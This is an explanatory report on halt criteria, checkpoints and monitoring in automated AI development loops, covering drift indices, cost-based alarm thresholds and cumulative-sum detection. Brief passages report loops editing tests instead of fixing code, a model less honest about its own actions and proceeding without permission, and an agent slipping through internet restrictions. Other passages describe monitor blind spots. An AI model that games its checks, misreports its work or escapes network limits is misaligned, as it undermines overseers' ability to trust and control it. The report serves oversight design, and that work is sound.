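# Checkpoints and halt criteria in automated and evolutionary AI development loops

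## How automated development loops work and where they can be stopped

In an automated development loop, software repeatedly generates candidate changes to an AI system, evaluates them and selects which to keep. The changes may affect a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the settings of a training run, or the prompts, tools and tests around a finished model. Engineers have long used such loops to tune training settings. Now that language models can write and run code, they increasingly propose the changes, and some loops run for days or weeks with little human attention.

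Halt criteria and checkpoints both make a loop stop and wait for people. A halt criterion is a rule, set in advance, that suspends the loop after a specified observation until a human decides what happens next. A checkpoint is a point in the loop where work must pass a specified review before it can continue. Where each can be placed depends on how the loop works.

### One round of the loop

A round starts from the incumbent, the version now in use. Software alters the incumbent to produce a candidate, the proposed new version, for example by changing a learning rate or rewriting a function. An evaluator then scores the candidate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "evaluator" for any mechanism that turns a candidate into a signal of quality, including proof checkers, test suites, models acting as judges and human raters. Finally,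 the acceptance gate, an automatic rule, decides whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. The next round starts from the surviving version.

Autoresearch, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, consists almost entirely of this cycle. Fortune (2026) described an agent (a language model that uses tools, step after step) with one file to modify, one metric to optimise and a fixed time limit for each experiment. The file is a training script and each run takes five minutes, according to the online notes *karpathy/autoresearch*. If the metric improves, the agent commits the change to the project's version history. If it gets worse, the agent resets the file to its earlier state. Running without pause, the loop could complete at most 288 experiments a day.

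### Population-based training

Population-based training varies hyperparameters, the settings that govern how training proceeds, such as the learning rate. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). They trained between 10 and 80 copies of a network side by side, each with its own settings. Every copy alternates training steps with evaluations. Once a copy has trained long enough since its last change (1 to 10 million steps of play in the game experiments), the software compares it with the others. In one version of the method, the software replaces the weights and settings of a copy in the bottom 20% with those of a random copy from the top 20%. It then multiplies each inherited setting by 1.2 or 0.8, at random, and training continues.

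On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game environments, population based training reached an average final performance of 106% of the human level, compared with 93% for a random search using the same number of copies. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) identifies greedy selection as a weakness of the method. Favouring whatever scores best now leads to lower performance later in training.

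Stopping such a population is harder than stopping a single run because it has no central process. Each copy reads a shared record and changes on its own schedule, so the copies are never all between rounds at once. Copying also spreads whatever the winning weights contain. Jaderberg and colleagues observed that agents with a lucky start in exploration spread quickly to more of the population, and a hidden fault in a high-scoring network would spread the same way.

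### An archive of coding agents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the cycle to an agent's own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. Since nobody can supply such proofs for practical systems, Zhang and colleagues substituted benchmark tests. Their system starts from one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, tests and other code around the model. The model stays frozen and the loop changes only the harness. One iteration on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems from GitHub, goes like this:

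1. The software draws a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent so far.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's log from a failed task and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The software tests the child on 10 tasks. A child that can still edit code gets 50 more, and one that then solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140.
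5. A child that compiles and can still edit code joins the archive. The software discards the rest.

The draw in step 1 favours strong agents with few descendants. If α is the share of tasks an agent solves and n the number of its working children, its weight in the draw is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.125 once it has three children. An agent that solves 20% of them and has no children gets about 0.047, so its chance of being selected is small but never zero.

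The acceptance gate here does not require the child to beat its parent. This is deliberate, because a poor agent may lead to a good one, and the best agent's lineage included two drops in score. Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working agent, the best score was 23.0%; when they always branched from the top scorer, it was 39.7%. These scores could be inflated because the loop selected agents partly by their results on the same tasks, but the winning agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in that run, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

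The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descent is, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. An agent like Live-SWE-Agent would already be using its new tools by the time of a review scheduled between rounds.

### A reinforcement learning run

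In reinforcement learning, the same cycle runs much faster and its parts are harder to see. An agent attempts a task and receives a reward, and the training software then adjusts the weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The attempts are the generation step, the reward is the evaluation, and the weight adjustment is the selection. Jaderberg and colleagues trained their game-playing agents this way and tracked performance by the average reward over the last ten episodes (complete attempts).

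A plain training run of this kind applies each update immediately, so no one can reject an update before it takes effect. Population-based training adds an acceptance gate by periodically selecting which models' weights to keep. Without such a gate, engineers depend on stopping the run and restoring a saved copy of the model. They also need that option for ordinary training failures. Jaderberg and colleagues note that these runs can collapse when an agent explores too little or has bad luck.

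### Refusing, ending, halting and returning

Four decisions can interrupt the flow of changes in a loop, and people often say "stop" for all of them.

| Decision | Occasion | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a candidate | The candidate fails the acceptance gate | The incumbent stays and the next round begins |
| Ending a search | The budget runs out, the target is met or scores stop rising | The loop finishes, with no suspicion of harm |
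| Halting for human review | An observation meets the halt criterion | The loop waits, unfinished, for a human decision |
| Returning to a saved state | A person or a rule rejects changes already made | An earlier version comes back, and work may resume or stay suspended |

Automated loops routinely refuse candidates. Only 51.3% of the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine generated on SWE-bench could still edit code, so the software discarded about 39 of 80. Halting at each refusal would have stopped the run nearly every other iteration for a failure the software had already handled. Halting makes sense when an observation casts doubt on something that refusing a candidate cannot fix, such as the tests themselves or the isolation of the machine on which candidates run.

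Accounts of autoresearch can blur the difference between ending a search and pausing it for human review. Fortune reports that Karpathy's instructions include stopping criteria for how long the loop should run and when the agent should report its results. The notes in *karpathy/autoresearch* record an instruction never to stop. The two accounts conflict, but both concern the end of a search, and neither describes an observation that would require the agent to suspend work and wait for a person. After a failed experiment, the loop rejects the result and resets to a saved state, but it doesn't have to notify anyone.

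"Checkpoint" also has two meanings. Machine-learning engineers commonly use it for a stored copy of model weights, as does *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026). From here on, "checkpoint" means only the review point defined at the start, and "saved state" means a stored copy of the weights, code and settings to which the loop can return. A saved state has to include the code and settings because an agent can improve while its model stays frozen. The Darwin Gödel Machine made its gains this way, so restoring its model's weights would undo none of them. The paper argues that rewriting the harness can widen what an agent is able to do without changing the model, so an auditor who checks only for retraining may miss the change. It proposes an experiment to test this but does not run it.

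Returning to an earlier checkpoint restores the system under development, but it does not recall messages an agent has already sent or delete files it has copied elsewhere.

### Levels of human involvement

Chen and colleagues sort loops by who validates an improvement. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews each change. In a human-on-the-loop system, automated signals show whether a change is an improvement, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. A closed loop generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all the papers in the survey fall in the human-on-the-loop group, though Chen and colleagues caution that they can see only what leading AI companies publish about their internal work.

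The types of human oversight are harder to separate in practice than in their definitions. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop at the delivery company Meituan that trains a customer-service model on its own confirmed failures. A candidate must at least match the deployed version in simulated conversations and an inspection of the results. It must then hold up in live service against the commercial model it is meant to replace, before a person approves the release. *CARE* classes this as human-on-the-loop, which is reasonable because the person approves releases but does not go through each automatic step of diagnosis and training.

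Chen and colleagues place A-Evolve-Training near the closed end. This system ran all the post-training (the training that follows the initial pass over text) of a 30-billion-parameter model. Over four rounds and several weeks, it proposed changes to data and method, launched runs and decided what to keep, with no human in the loop. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the top human entry scored 0.87. People had still chosen its objective and the range of changes it could make.

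The effectiveness of a development loop depends on more than the model's autonomy. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines "operational closure" as the fraction of a potential gain that survives the full development process and feeds into further research. A laboratory with many human reviewers can score high if they evaluate and integrate the machine's work efficiently, while a highly autonomous agent scores low if its output keeps failing evaluation. A human checkpoint therefore need not slow progress much, provided the review is quick.

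Most figures on how much AI development is automated today come from the developers. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Anthropic found no area where Claude works fully autonomously. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite the company's claim that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. METR, which tests AI models, has assessed the acceleration at Anthropic from outside. Globaia, in its summary of that work, calls the result a subjective estimate about one laboratory and notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

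### An example loop

We can use a hypothetical loop with round numbers to calculate what a halt criterion catches and what its drawbacks are. The loop has one incumbent and tests 100 candidates a day. We assume, without measurements to support the figure, that 2 of every 1,000 candidates carry a harmful change, such as a patch that switches off a security check. The pace is realistic, since the Darwin Gödel Machine produced about 6 candidates a day and autoresearch could run almost 300.

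If a loop produces 100 candidates a day and each has a 0.2% chance of being harmful, a harmful candidate appears every five days on average, or 73 times a year. If the candidates are independent, the chance of at least one harmful candidate is 1 − 0.998<sup>100</sup>, or about 18%, in a day, 75% in a week, and 99.8% in thirty days. A harmful change can also raise the score, in which case it may pass the acceptance gate, and later candidates will build on it.

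The loop is "human-on-the-loop", meaning that the gate accepts and rejects candidates by itself, and people step in when the loop halts or reaches a checkpoint. The loop can stop before a new candidate runs for the first time, before a candidate replaces the incumbent, between rounds, or before a new incumbent goes into service outside the loop. A halt when nothing was wrong is a false alarm, and a harmful change that the halt criterion lets pass is a missed detection. On an average day, there are 99.8 opportunities for a false alarm and 0.2 for a missed detection.

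## What can trigger a halt

A halt criterion has five parts: the quantity observed, the level that triggers the halt, the time or number of rounds over which the observation counts, what stops, and the person who may lift the halt. "Stop if behaviour is concerning" specifies none of them. The table shows what each omission leaves undecided and how a complete criterion for the example loop could settle it.

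| Part | Left open by the vague rule | Complete criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Which behaviour, and in which record | Attempts by candidates to connect to addresses outside an approved list |
| Level | How much is too much | Three attempts |
| Window | Whether old events still count | One calendar day |
| Scope | Whether one candidate, this loop or every loop stops | All generation, testing and adoption in this loop |
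| Who may lift it | Whether the engineer waiting for results may restart the loop | A security reviewer who does not work on the loop |

If a rule doesn't specify a quantity and a level, two engineers can follow it, read the same log and make opposite decisions. The time window for counting attempts also matters. Suppose that 1% of the loop's 100 daily candidates attempt such a connection harmlessly, perhaps because a software package looks for updates. If all past attempts count, the third arrives after three days on average, so even a healthy loop soon halts. With a one-day window, the chance of three or more harmless attempts is about 8% on any given day.

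The scope of a halt needs care wherever several processes share results. In population-based training, suspending one copy of a network does not stop the copies that have already inherited its weights. After a July 2026 security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI chose which runs to halt based on what they could do. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company stopped frontier models from producing output in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each workload separately before letting it resume.

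The same post contains a halt rule with nearly all five parts. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI does not say who may lift the pause.

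OpenAI also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern, so up to an hour could pass before the pause. In that time, the example loop would test about four more candidates, and autoresearch could run twelve experiments. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news account of OpenAI's November safeguards, describes a faster response. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and research systems can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

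### Spent budgets and stalled progress

A budget limits rounds, time or money. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, recommends a budget ceiling for every unattended loop and separate names for the ways a loop can finish: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled and exhausted. An exhausted budget must never count as success, because the last version produced could then pass for finished work. Macedo classified 50 loops from a public catalogue by hand and found that 74% named their end states and 36% included human approval. The sample comes from a single catalogue of loops for coding agents, so the percentages are weak evidence of how AI companies run their own loops.

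Budgets are poor protection against early harm. A limit of 1,000 candidates would stop the example loop after ten days, by which time it would have generated two harmful candidates on average. Nested loops can also exceed the intended budget. If each of 20 rounds starts a smaller loop with its own limit of 20 rounds, the total can reach 400, so Macedo calls for a combined limit.

There is still a theoretical reason to set limits. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if proposed programs may refer to themselves and run without limit, no acceptance gate that always reaches a decision can guarantee that it will accept every real improvement and reject everything else. This holds even if the gate makes random choices or is hidden from the software that proposes the programs. Restrictions such as timeouts and finite numbers of candidates make guarantees possible again, but only within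 those limits.

A no-progress rule stops a loop that keeps using resources but is no longer improving. In Macedo's example, a loop that writes software tests stops after two consecutive rounds without progress. The same rule would suit the Darwin Gödel Machine poorly, since nearly half of its new agents could not edit code. If we count each of those agents as a round without progress and assume that failures are independent, the rule would stop the 80-round run after about six rounds on average.

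A no-progress rule cannot detect a harmful change that raises the score, because a higher score counts as progress. Budget and no-progress rules are halt criteria only if, after one of them triggers, the loop waits for a person to decide whether to continue.

### Loss of an earlier ability

A version that improves on one measure can get worse on others. An exact trigger for this would halt the loop if the incumbent's score on a fixed set of older tasks falls more than 0.5 points below a reference score. If the reference is the previous version's score, the loop could lose 0.4 points per round for 25 rounds, 10 points in total, without halting. Using the best earlier version's score instead would halt it in the second round. Neither comparison detects the loss of an ability that the tasks don't test.

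A recent loss of this kind affected GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Compared with its predecessor, the model was less honest about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI cancelled the release but hoped to train further models from the same base. In this report's terms, it refused a candidate, and the development loop could continue.

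### Unauthorised actions and changes to the evaluator

An unauthorised action can justify a halt even when every test score is good, as in the table's connection rule. Such rules work best when permissions are explicit, and they work poorly when a series of individually allowed steps produces a forbidden result. They also require someone to have foreseen the action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, during which staff observed failures that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use.

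In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring on this scale requires extra computation equal to roughly 20% of the model use being monitored. A halt may also come too late to prevent the action that triggered it. In September, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. The company then paused training on its most capable models.

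Changes to the evaluator need their own trigger because they cast doubt on other results. Macedo describes loops that edit a test instead of fixing the code it checks. For an exact criterion, the loop could compute a digital fingerprint of the test files and scoring code before every round and halt if it differs from the approved copy's.

Autoresearch reduces this risk by letting its agent edit only the training script. As kfchou points out in notes on the project, the evaluation then stays fixed while the training code changes. A fingerprint rule is also triggered by legitimate corrections to a broken test. It misses a candidate that hard-codes the expected answers, because the test files do not change. A fingerprint also cannot show that the approved test measured the right thing.

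### How SAHOO measures drift and broken constraints

Drift is a gradual departure from the original goal, often in steps too small to notice individually. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, March 2026) tests a system that tracks drift, checks fixed constraints and estimates the risk of losing earlier gains. The test used Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. In each cycle, the model answers a task, software evaluates the answer, and the evaluation goes into a new prompt for the next attempt. The paper calls the result an improved model but describes no retraining between cycles, so the experiment is closer to repeated revision of an answer than to a loop that builds new AI systems.

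Their Goal Drift Index (GDI) combines four comparisons with the model's starting behaviour:

- Semantic drift, S, compares the meaning of the first and current answers through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. It equals (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, so it is 0 for identical embeddings and 0.5 for unrelated ones.
- Distributional drift, D, measures how far a collection of recent embeddings has moved from the original collection.
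- Structural drift, F, averages the proportional changes in features such as length, number of lines and use of code blocks, with each change capped at 1.
- Lexical drift, L, compares how often words occur in the two answers.

The weights that Sahoo and colleagues learned give

GDI = 0.38S + 0.29D + 0.21F + 0.12L,

and the run stops if the index exceeds 0.44. Comparing with the start, rather than with the previous cycle, lets small changes add up. The weights also create a blind spot. Semantic drift contributes at most 0.38, so even a complete reversal of meaning cannot stop a run unless another component moves too. Inserting the word "not" into a safety instruction could barely change any of the four. And if the original behaviour was already bad, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge, a low index only shows that it has stayed that way.

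The constraint score is the fraction of fixed requirements, such as valid Python code or no invented facts, that an answer meets. The stopping rule applies only when this score reaches zero. An answer that breaks four of five constraints scores 0.2, so the cycles continue, with the violations listed in the next prompt. A single violation should be enough to stop the cycles when it is something like disabling a security check, though even the strictest constraint rule would miss requirements that nobody has written down.

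To estimate regression risk, software fits a straight line to earlier quality scores and predicts the next one, Q̂. The estimated chance of falling more than a margin δ below the best earlier score is

R = Φ((Q<sub>max</sub> − δ − Q̂) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the earlier scores. Suppose the best score is 0.80, the margin 0.05, the prediction 0.77 and σ 0.04. The risk is then 31%. Sahoo and colleagues report a main risk threshold of 0.803, which in this example would stop the run only if the predicted score fell to about 0.72. A steep downward trend can raise the estimate further.

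A run ends as soon as one of five conditions holds, with the constraint rule taking priority:

1. Quality changes by less than 0.01 for three consecutive cycles.
2. Regression risk exceeds its threshold.
3. The constraint score is zero.
4. The run reaches its maximum number of cycles, which was 20 in the main experiments.
5. The GDI exceeds its threshold.

To set the thresholds, Sahoo and colleagues ran 18 calibration tasks for three cycles each, which gave 54 observations, though another passage in the paper gives the number of tasks as six. People labelled which answers had drifted substantially, and software selected the GDI threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real drift caught. Even 54 observations are a small basis for a threshold used in runs of up to 20 cycles. The method allows a different threshold for each of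 the three task types, but the reported value is 0.44 for all of them.

### What the SAHOO experiments found

The main experiments covered 189 tasks, divided equally between programming, mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Measure | Programming | Mathematics | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, start to end | 0.672 to 0.795 | 0.689 to 0.805 | 0.678 to 0.704 |
| Relative gain | 18.3% | 16.8% | 3.8% |
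| Mean GDI | 0.320 | 0.330 | 0.354 |
| Constraint violations | 0 | 0 | 170 |

More than half of the truthfulness violations were fabrications, and another 48 were overconfident claims. Programming and mathematics have rules that software can check easily, which probably explains part of the contrast.

Average drift stayed below the 0.44 threshold in every domain, but individual values varied. For programming, the standard deviation was 0.120, which puts the threshold exactly one standard deviation above the mean. If the values follow a bell curve, about 16% of them are above the threshold.

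Inconsistent figures make it hard to tell how well the stopping rules in Sahoo and colleagues' paper worked. They report in one place that 27.5% of tasks converged (their quality levelled off) and in another that 91.5% did. They count 3,780 cycles, which is exactly the total if all 189 tasks had run to the 20-cycle limit and no rule had ended any of them early. They also attribute 117 regressions to a single task, which is possible within 20 cycles only if one cycle can count several times.

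Sahoo and colleagues also did not run a comparison without the safeguards, so their suggestion that unmonitored improvement would probably show more drift is untested. The experiments show that software can compute these measures while answers improve, but not that the measures prevented harm.

In an appendix, Sahoo and colleagues recommend that people review the logs every 10 to 20 cycles, but they did not compare different intervals or measure what reviewers caught. Their results suggest that reviews should start earlier. Among the 16 tasks that did not converge (under the count that gives a 91.5% convergence rate), the first threshold breach came after 4.5 cycles on average, so a first review at cycle 10 would typically come more than five cycles later. In the discussion section, they also suggest ending runs after 5 to 7 cycles, before the first review would take place. For high-stakes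 uses, they suggest in the appendix adding human verification between cycles.

How often people would review the logs at this interval depends on what one cycle contains. They would review them five to ten times a day if a cycle were one candidate in the example loop, but would wait months between reviews if it were a week of training.

### Continue by default or stop by default

SAHOO's rules let a run continue unless a measurement crosses a limit. Autoresearch goes further. Its instructions, as quoted by kfchou, tell the agent to "continue working indefinitely until manually stopped", since its user might be asleep. A run that continues by default will keep going if the monitor breaks or measures the wrong thing, just as it would if nothing were wrong.

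Under a stop-by-default rule, work waits until someone shows that it is safe to proceed. OpenAI's post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for such a rule, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls this standard aspirational, so for now how strict the rule is depends on what documentation reviewers accept. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use, and another before external release.

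OpenAI's 30-minute rule combines the two defaults. Work continues while there is no alert, but after a serious alert the teams must pause unless they can show that nothing is wrong. This protects against hesitation after an alert, but it doesn't help if the monitor misses the event.

The main objection to stopping by default is that it requires so much review. Spending 15 minutes on each candidate in the example loop would take 9,125 hours a year, or about five full-time reviewers. A requirement for proof can also be impossible to meet in practice, as with Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine. Stopping by default is more practical at a few consequential points, such as before a large training run or a release, while continuing by default suits cheap, reversible experiments inside a secure sandbox.

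Suppose a programming candidate raises quality from 0.74 to 0.78 while its GDI rises from 0.30 to 0.41, with all constraints met and little regression risk. Under SAHOO's five rules, the loop continues because quality is still improving and GDI is below the limit of 0.44. But the average 95% confidence interval in the experiments extended about 0.042 on either side of a measured GDI, so the candidate's true GDI could be as high as 0.452, which is over the limit.

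Sahoo and colleagues also propose dividing the latest gain in quality by the latest increase in drift. Here the ratio is 0.04 / 0.11, or 0.36. A high ratio is a reason to continue and a low one is a reason to stop or return to a saved state, but they set no cut-off, and their published figures don't supply one. In the truthfulness tasks, the mean gain of 0.026 divided by the mean drift of 0.354 is 0.07, while the average ratio they report is 0.60.

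It isn't possible to tell from the numbers alone what has changed. The candidate may have adopted a clearer way of structuring code, or it may have gained speed by removing checks on user input. A continue-by-default rule would accept the candidate in either case, while a stop-by-default rule would hold it until someone had read the changed code. In the example loop, the incumbent can stay in service during that review, so waiting only delays an improvement, whereas if the wrong candidate were accepted, every version built on it would lack the checks. A sensible compromise is to let routine candidates through but require a person's approval when the score rises and drift since the last human-reviewed version exceeds a fixed amount. The loop would stop adopting new candidates during the review but could continue testing them.

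## Setting the threshold between false alarms and missed detections

Holding a doubtful candidate for review takes time, and letting it through risks building on a fault. The right threshold for halting depends on how bad a delay is compared with a missed fault, and on how common harmful candidates are.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability, given everything observed so far, that something harmful has happened. Write C<sub>FA</sub> for the cost of a false alarm and C<sub>MD</sub> for the cost of a missed detection. If the loop halts, the expected loss is (1 − p)C<sub>FA</sub>, because the halt is wasted only when nothing was wrong. If the loop continues, the expected loss is pC<sub>MD</sub>. Halting is therefore cheaper when pC<sub>MD</sub> is greater than (1 − p)C<sub>FA</sub>, which rearranges to

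p > C<sub>FA</sub> / (C<sub>FA</sub> + C<sub>MD</sub>).

The general principle, to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the formula in the form above. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the halt level is 50%. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the level is 1/101, or about 1%, so the loop should stop even for a change that is 98% likely to be sound.

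The formula assumes that correct decisions cause no loss. In practice, a halt for a real fault also idles the loop, so C<sub>MD</sub> should include only the extra loss from letting the fault through. Losses can also differ between candidates, in which case each candidate gets its own threshold, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* points out. An edit to the wording of a prompt might have a threshold of 10%, and an edit to the sandbox's network settings might have one of 0.1%.

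The rule also needs p to be a real probability. Many monitors produce a suspicion score between 0 and 1 that only ranks candidates, and *To do or not to do* (2021) warns that such scores aren't enough for a cost-based threshold. The scores must be calibrated so that, for example, about 30 of every 100 candidates with a score of 0.3 are harmful.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the example loop has a detector that catches 90% of harmful changes and flags 1% of sound ones. At the assumed rate of 2 harmful changes per 1,000, a run of 10,000 candidates (100 days of work) contains 20 harmful changes and 9,980 sound ones. The detector catches 18 of the 20, misses 2 and raises about 100 false alarms. About 15% of all alarms (18 of 118) are real.

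This share is low because of the base rate, the proportion of all candidates that are harmful. The loop produces 499 sound candidates for every harmful one, so even a 1% error rate on the sound ones produces about five false alarms for every real one. If engineers had tested the same detector on equal numbers of harmful and sound changes, 99% of its alarms would have been real, and they might have expected the same in service.

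Halting on every alarm is still the right policy if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, because the 15% chance that an alarm is real is far above the 1% halt level. We can check this by adding up the harm over the 10,000 candidates, counting each false alarm as one unit and each miss as 100. Halting on every alarm causes about 300 units of harm, 100 from false alarms and 200 from the two misses. Ignoring the detector causes 2,000, since all 20 harmful changes get through. Halting for every candidate causes 9,980, since every harmless change becomes a false alarm.

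The policy breaks even when a miss is about 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm, because the detector raises about 5.5 false alarms for each true one (99.8 / 18). Below that ratio, it would be better to switch the detector off. Among the 9,882 candidates that the detector does not flag, 2 are harmful, so halting for every unflagged candidate as well is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 4,940 times as bad as a false alarm. Some harms may be that serious, such as a change that lets a model copy itself to outside computers. For these harms, the cost rule calls for reviewing every candidate, flagged or not.

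### When the costs or the base rate are guesses

Nobody knows these costs precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough. Any cost ratio between 5.5 and 4,940 leads to the same policy, so an engineer who estimates it at 20 and a colleague who estimates it at 2,000 would both halt on every alarm and only on alarms.

The base rate is harder to estimate because the records omit harmful changes that no one caught. The table shows how the same detector performs if the assumed rate is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

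| Harmful candidates | Caught in 10,000 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1.8 of 2 | 100 | 1.8% | 56 |
| 0.2% | 18 of 20 | 100 | 15% | 5.5 |
| 2% | 180 of 200 | 98 | 65% | 0.5 |

At a cost ratio of 100, halting on every alarm is right in all three rows. This holds as long as the share of harmful candidates is between about 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 11. Below that range, so few alarms are real that ignoring them is better, and above it, the loop should halt on unflagged candidates too.

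Guesses matter more once engineers can choose how sensitive the detector is. If π is the base rate, the expected cost per candidate is

C<sub>MD</sub> × π × (miss rate) + C<sub>FA</sub> × (1 − π) × (false-alarm rate).

*Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) uses an expression of this kind to set cutoffs for medical tests. It keeps the costs and the base rate as separate terms for clarity, though they could be multiplied together. For rare harms, overestimating either the base rate or the cost of a miss by a factor of two has almost the same effect.

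Suppose a more sensitive setting catches 99% of harmful changes but flags 5% of sound ones. Over 10,000 candidates, it catches 1.8 more harmful changes than the old setting and raises 399 more false alarms. The switch is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 222 times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers would therefore switch if they judged a miss to be 500 times as bad, but not if they judged it to be 100 times as bad.

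*Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) shows how far a threshold can move when the relative weight of the two errors is a guess. On Wikipedia, a false alarm is the worse error because it brands an honest edit as vandalism. The study tried weighting it from 1 to 50 times as heavily as a miss. Above 30, the best threshold was so high that the classifier no longer separated vandalism from honest edits. Choosing a threshold by trial on a set of labelled examples led to less weighted error than using the formula. That method works well when there are many labelled examples, but the example loop would produce only 20 harmful changes in 100 days, and its operators would know about only those that someone had caught.

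Each false alarm may also do more harm as their number grows, because reviewers who face many of them may start to read alarms carelessly.

### Repeated looks

A detector's error rate applies to a single check, but a loop repeats the check every round. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate per round and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 40 rounds is 1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or 87%. Keeping that chance at 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.13% per round, and a test that strict misses more real faults.

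Monitoring tools often do not correct for this problem. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies how to monitor a language model that judges the output of an AI product. A common way to check whether the judge has changed is to compare its recent scores with human scores using a z-test, a standard test for a difference in averages, at the 5% level. Li re-ran this test on a rolling window after every new observation, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of streams with no change. On streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change. Successive windows share most of their data, so the formula for independent rounds does not give the 75%, but the cause is the same. Each repeat of a 5% test adds another chance of a false alarm, which raises the overall error rate above 5%.

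Dividing a total of 5% among the rounds works if engineers know in advance how many rounds there will be. But in a loop that runs indefinitely, any fixed false-alarm rate per round, however small, will eventually produce a false alarm. Statisticians who study this kind of monitoring therefore usually set a target for the mean time to a false alarm, also called the average run length, and look for the method that detects a real change soonest while meeting that target.

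### The cumulative-sum detector

The best-known method is the cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It adds up evidence from successive rounds, so it can pick up a change too small to show in any one of them. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe the procedure, which in a development loop would run as follows:

1. Engineers specify two probability distributions for the observation: f<sub>0</sub> for a healthy loop and f<sub>1</sub> for a loop with the fault they want to detect.
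2. After each round, software computes the log-likelihood ratio ℓ = ln(f<sub>1</sub>(x) / f<sub>0</sub>(x)) for the new observation x. This is positive if x fits the fault better and negative if it fits the healthy loop better.
3. The software adds ℓ to a running total W and resets the total to zero if it has become negative: W<sub>n</sub> = max(0, W<sub>n−1</sub> + ℓ<sub>n</sub>).
4. The loop halts when W reaches a fixed level h.

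We can apply this to the network connections from the earlier halt criterion, treating each candidate as one round. In a healthy loop 1% of candidates attempt an unapproved connection, and we assume a fault would raise that to 8%. Each candidate that makes an attempt then adds ln 8, or 2.08, to the total, and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.073. After the fault begins, the total rises by about 0.1 per round on average (0.08 × 2.08 − 0.92 × 0.073). This average is the information gained per round in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. In a healthy loop the total would fall by about 0.05 per round on average without the reset.

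The reset keeps a long healthy period from hiding a later fault. Without it, 3,000 healthy candidates would lower the total to about −155, and a new fault would need about 1,550 rounds to bring it back to zero. With the reset, a single attempt no longer affects the total after 29 quiet candidates.

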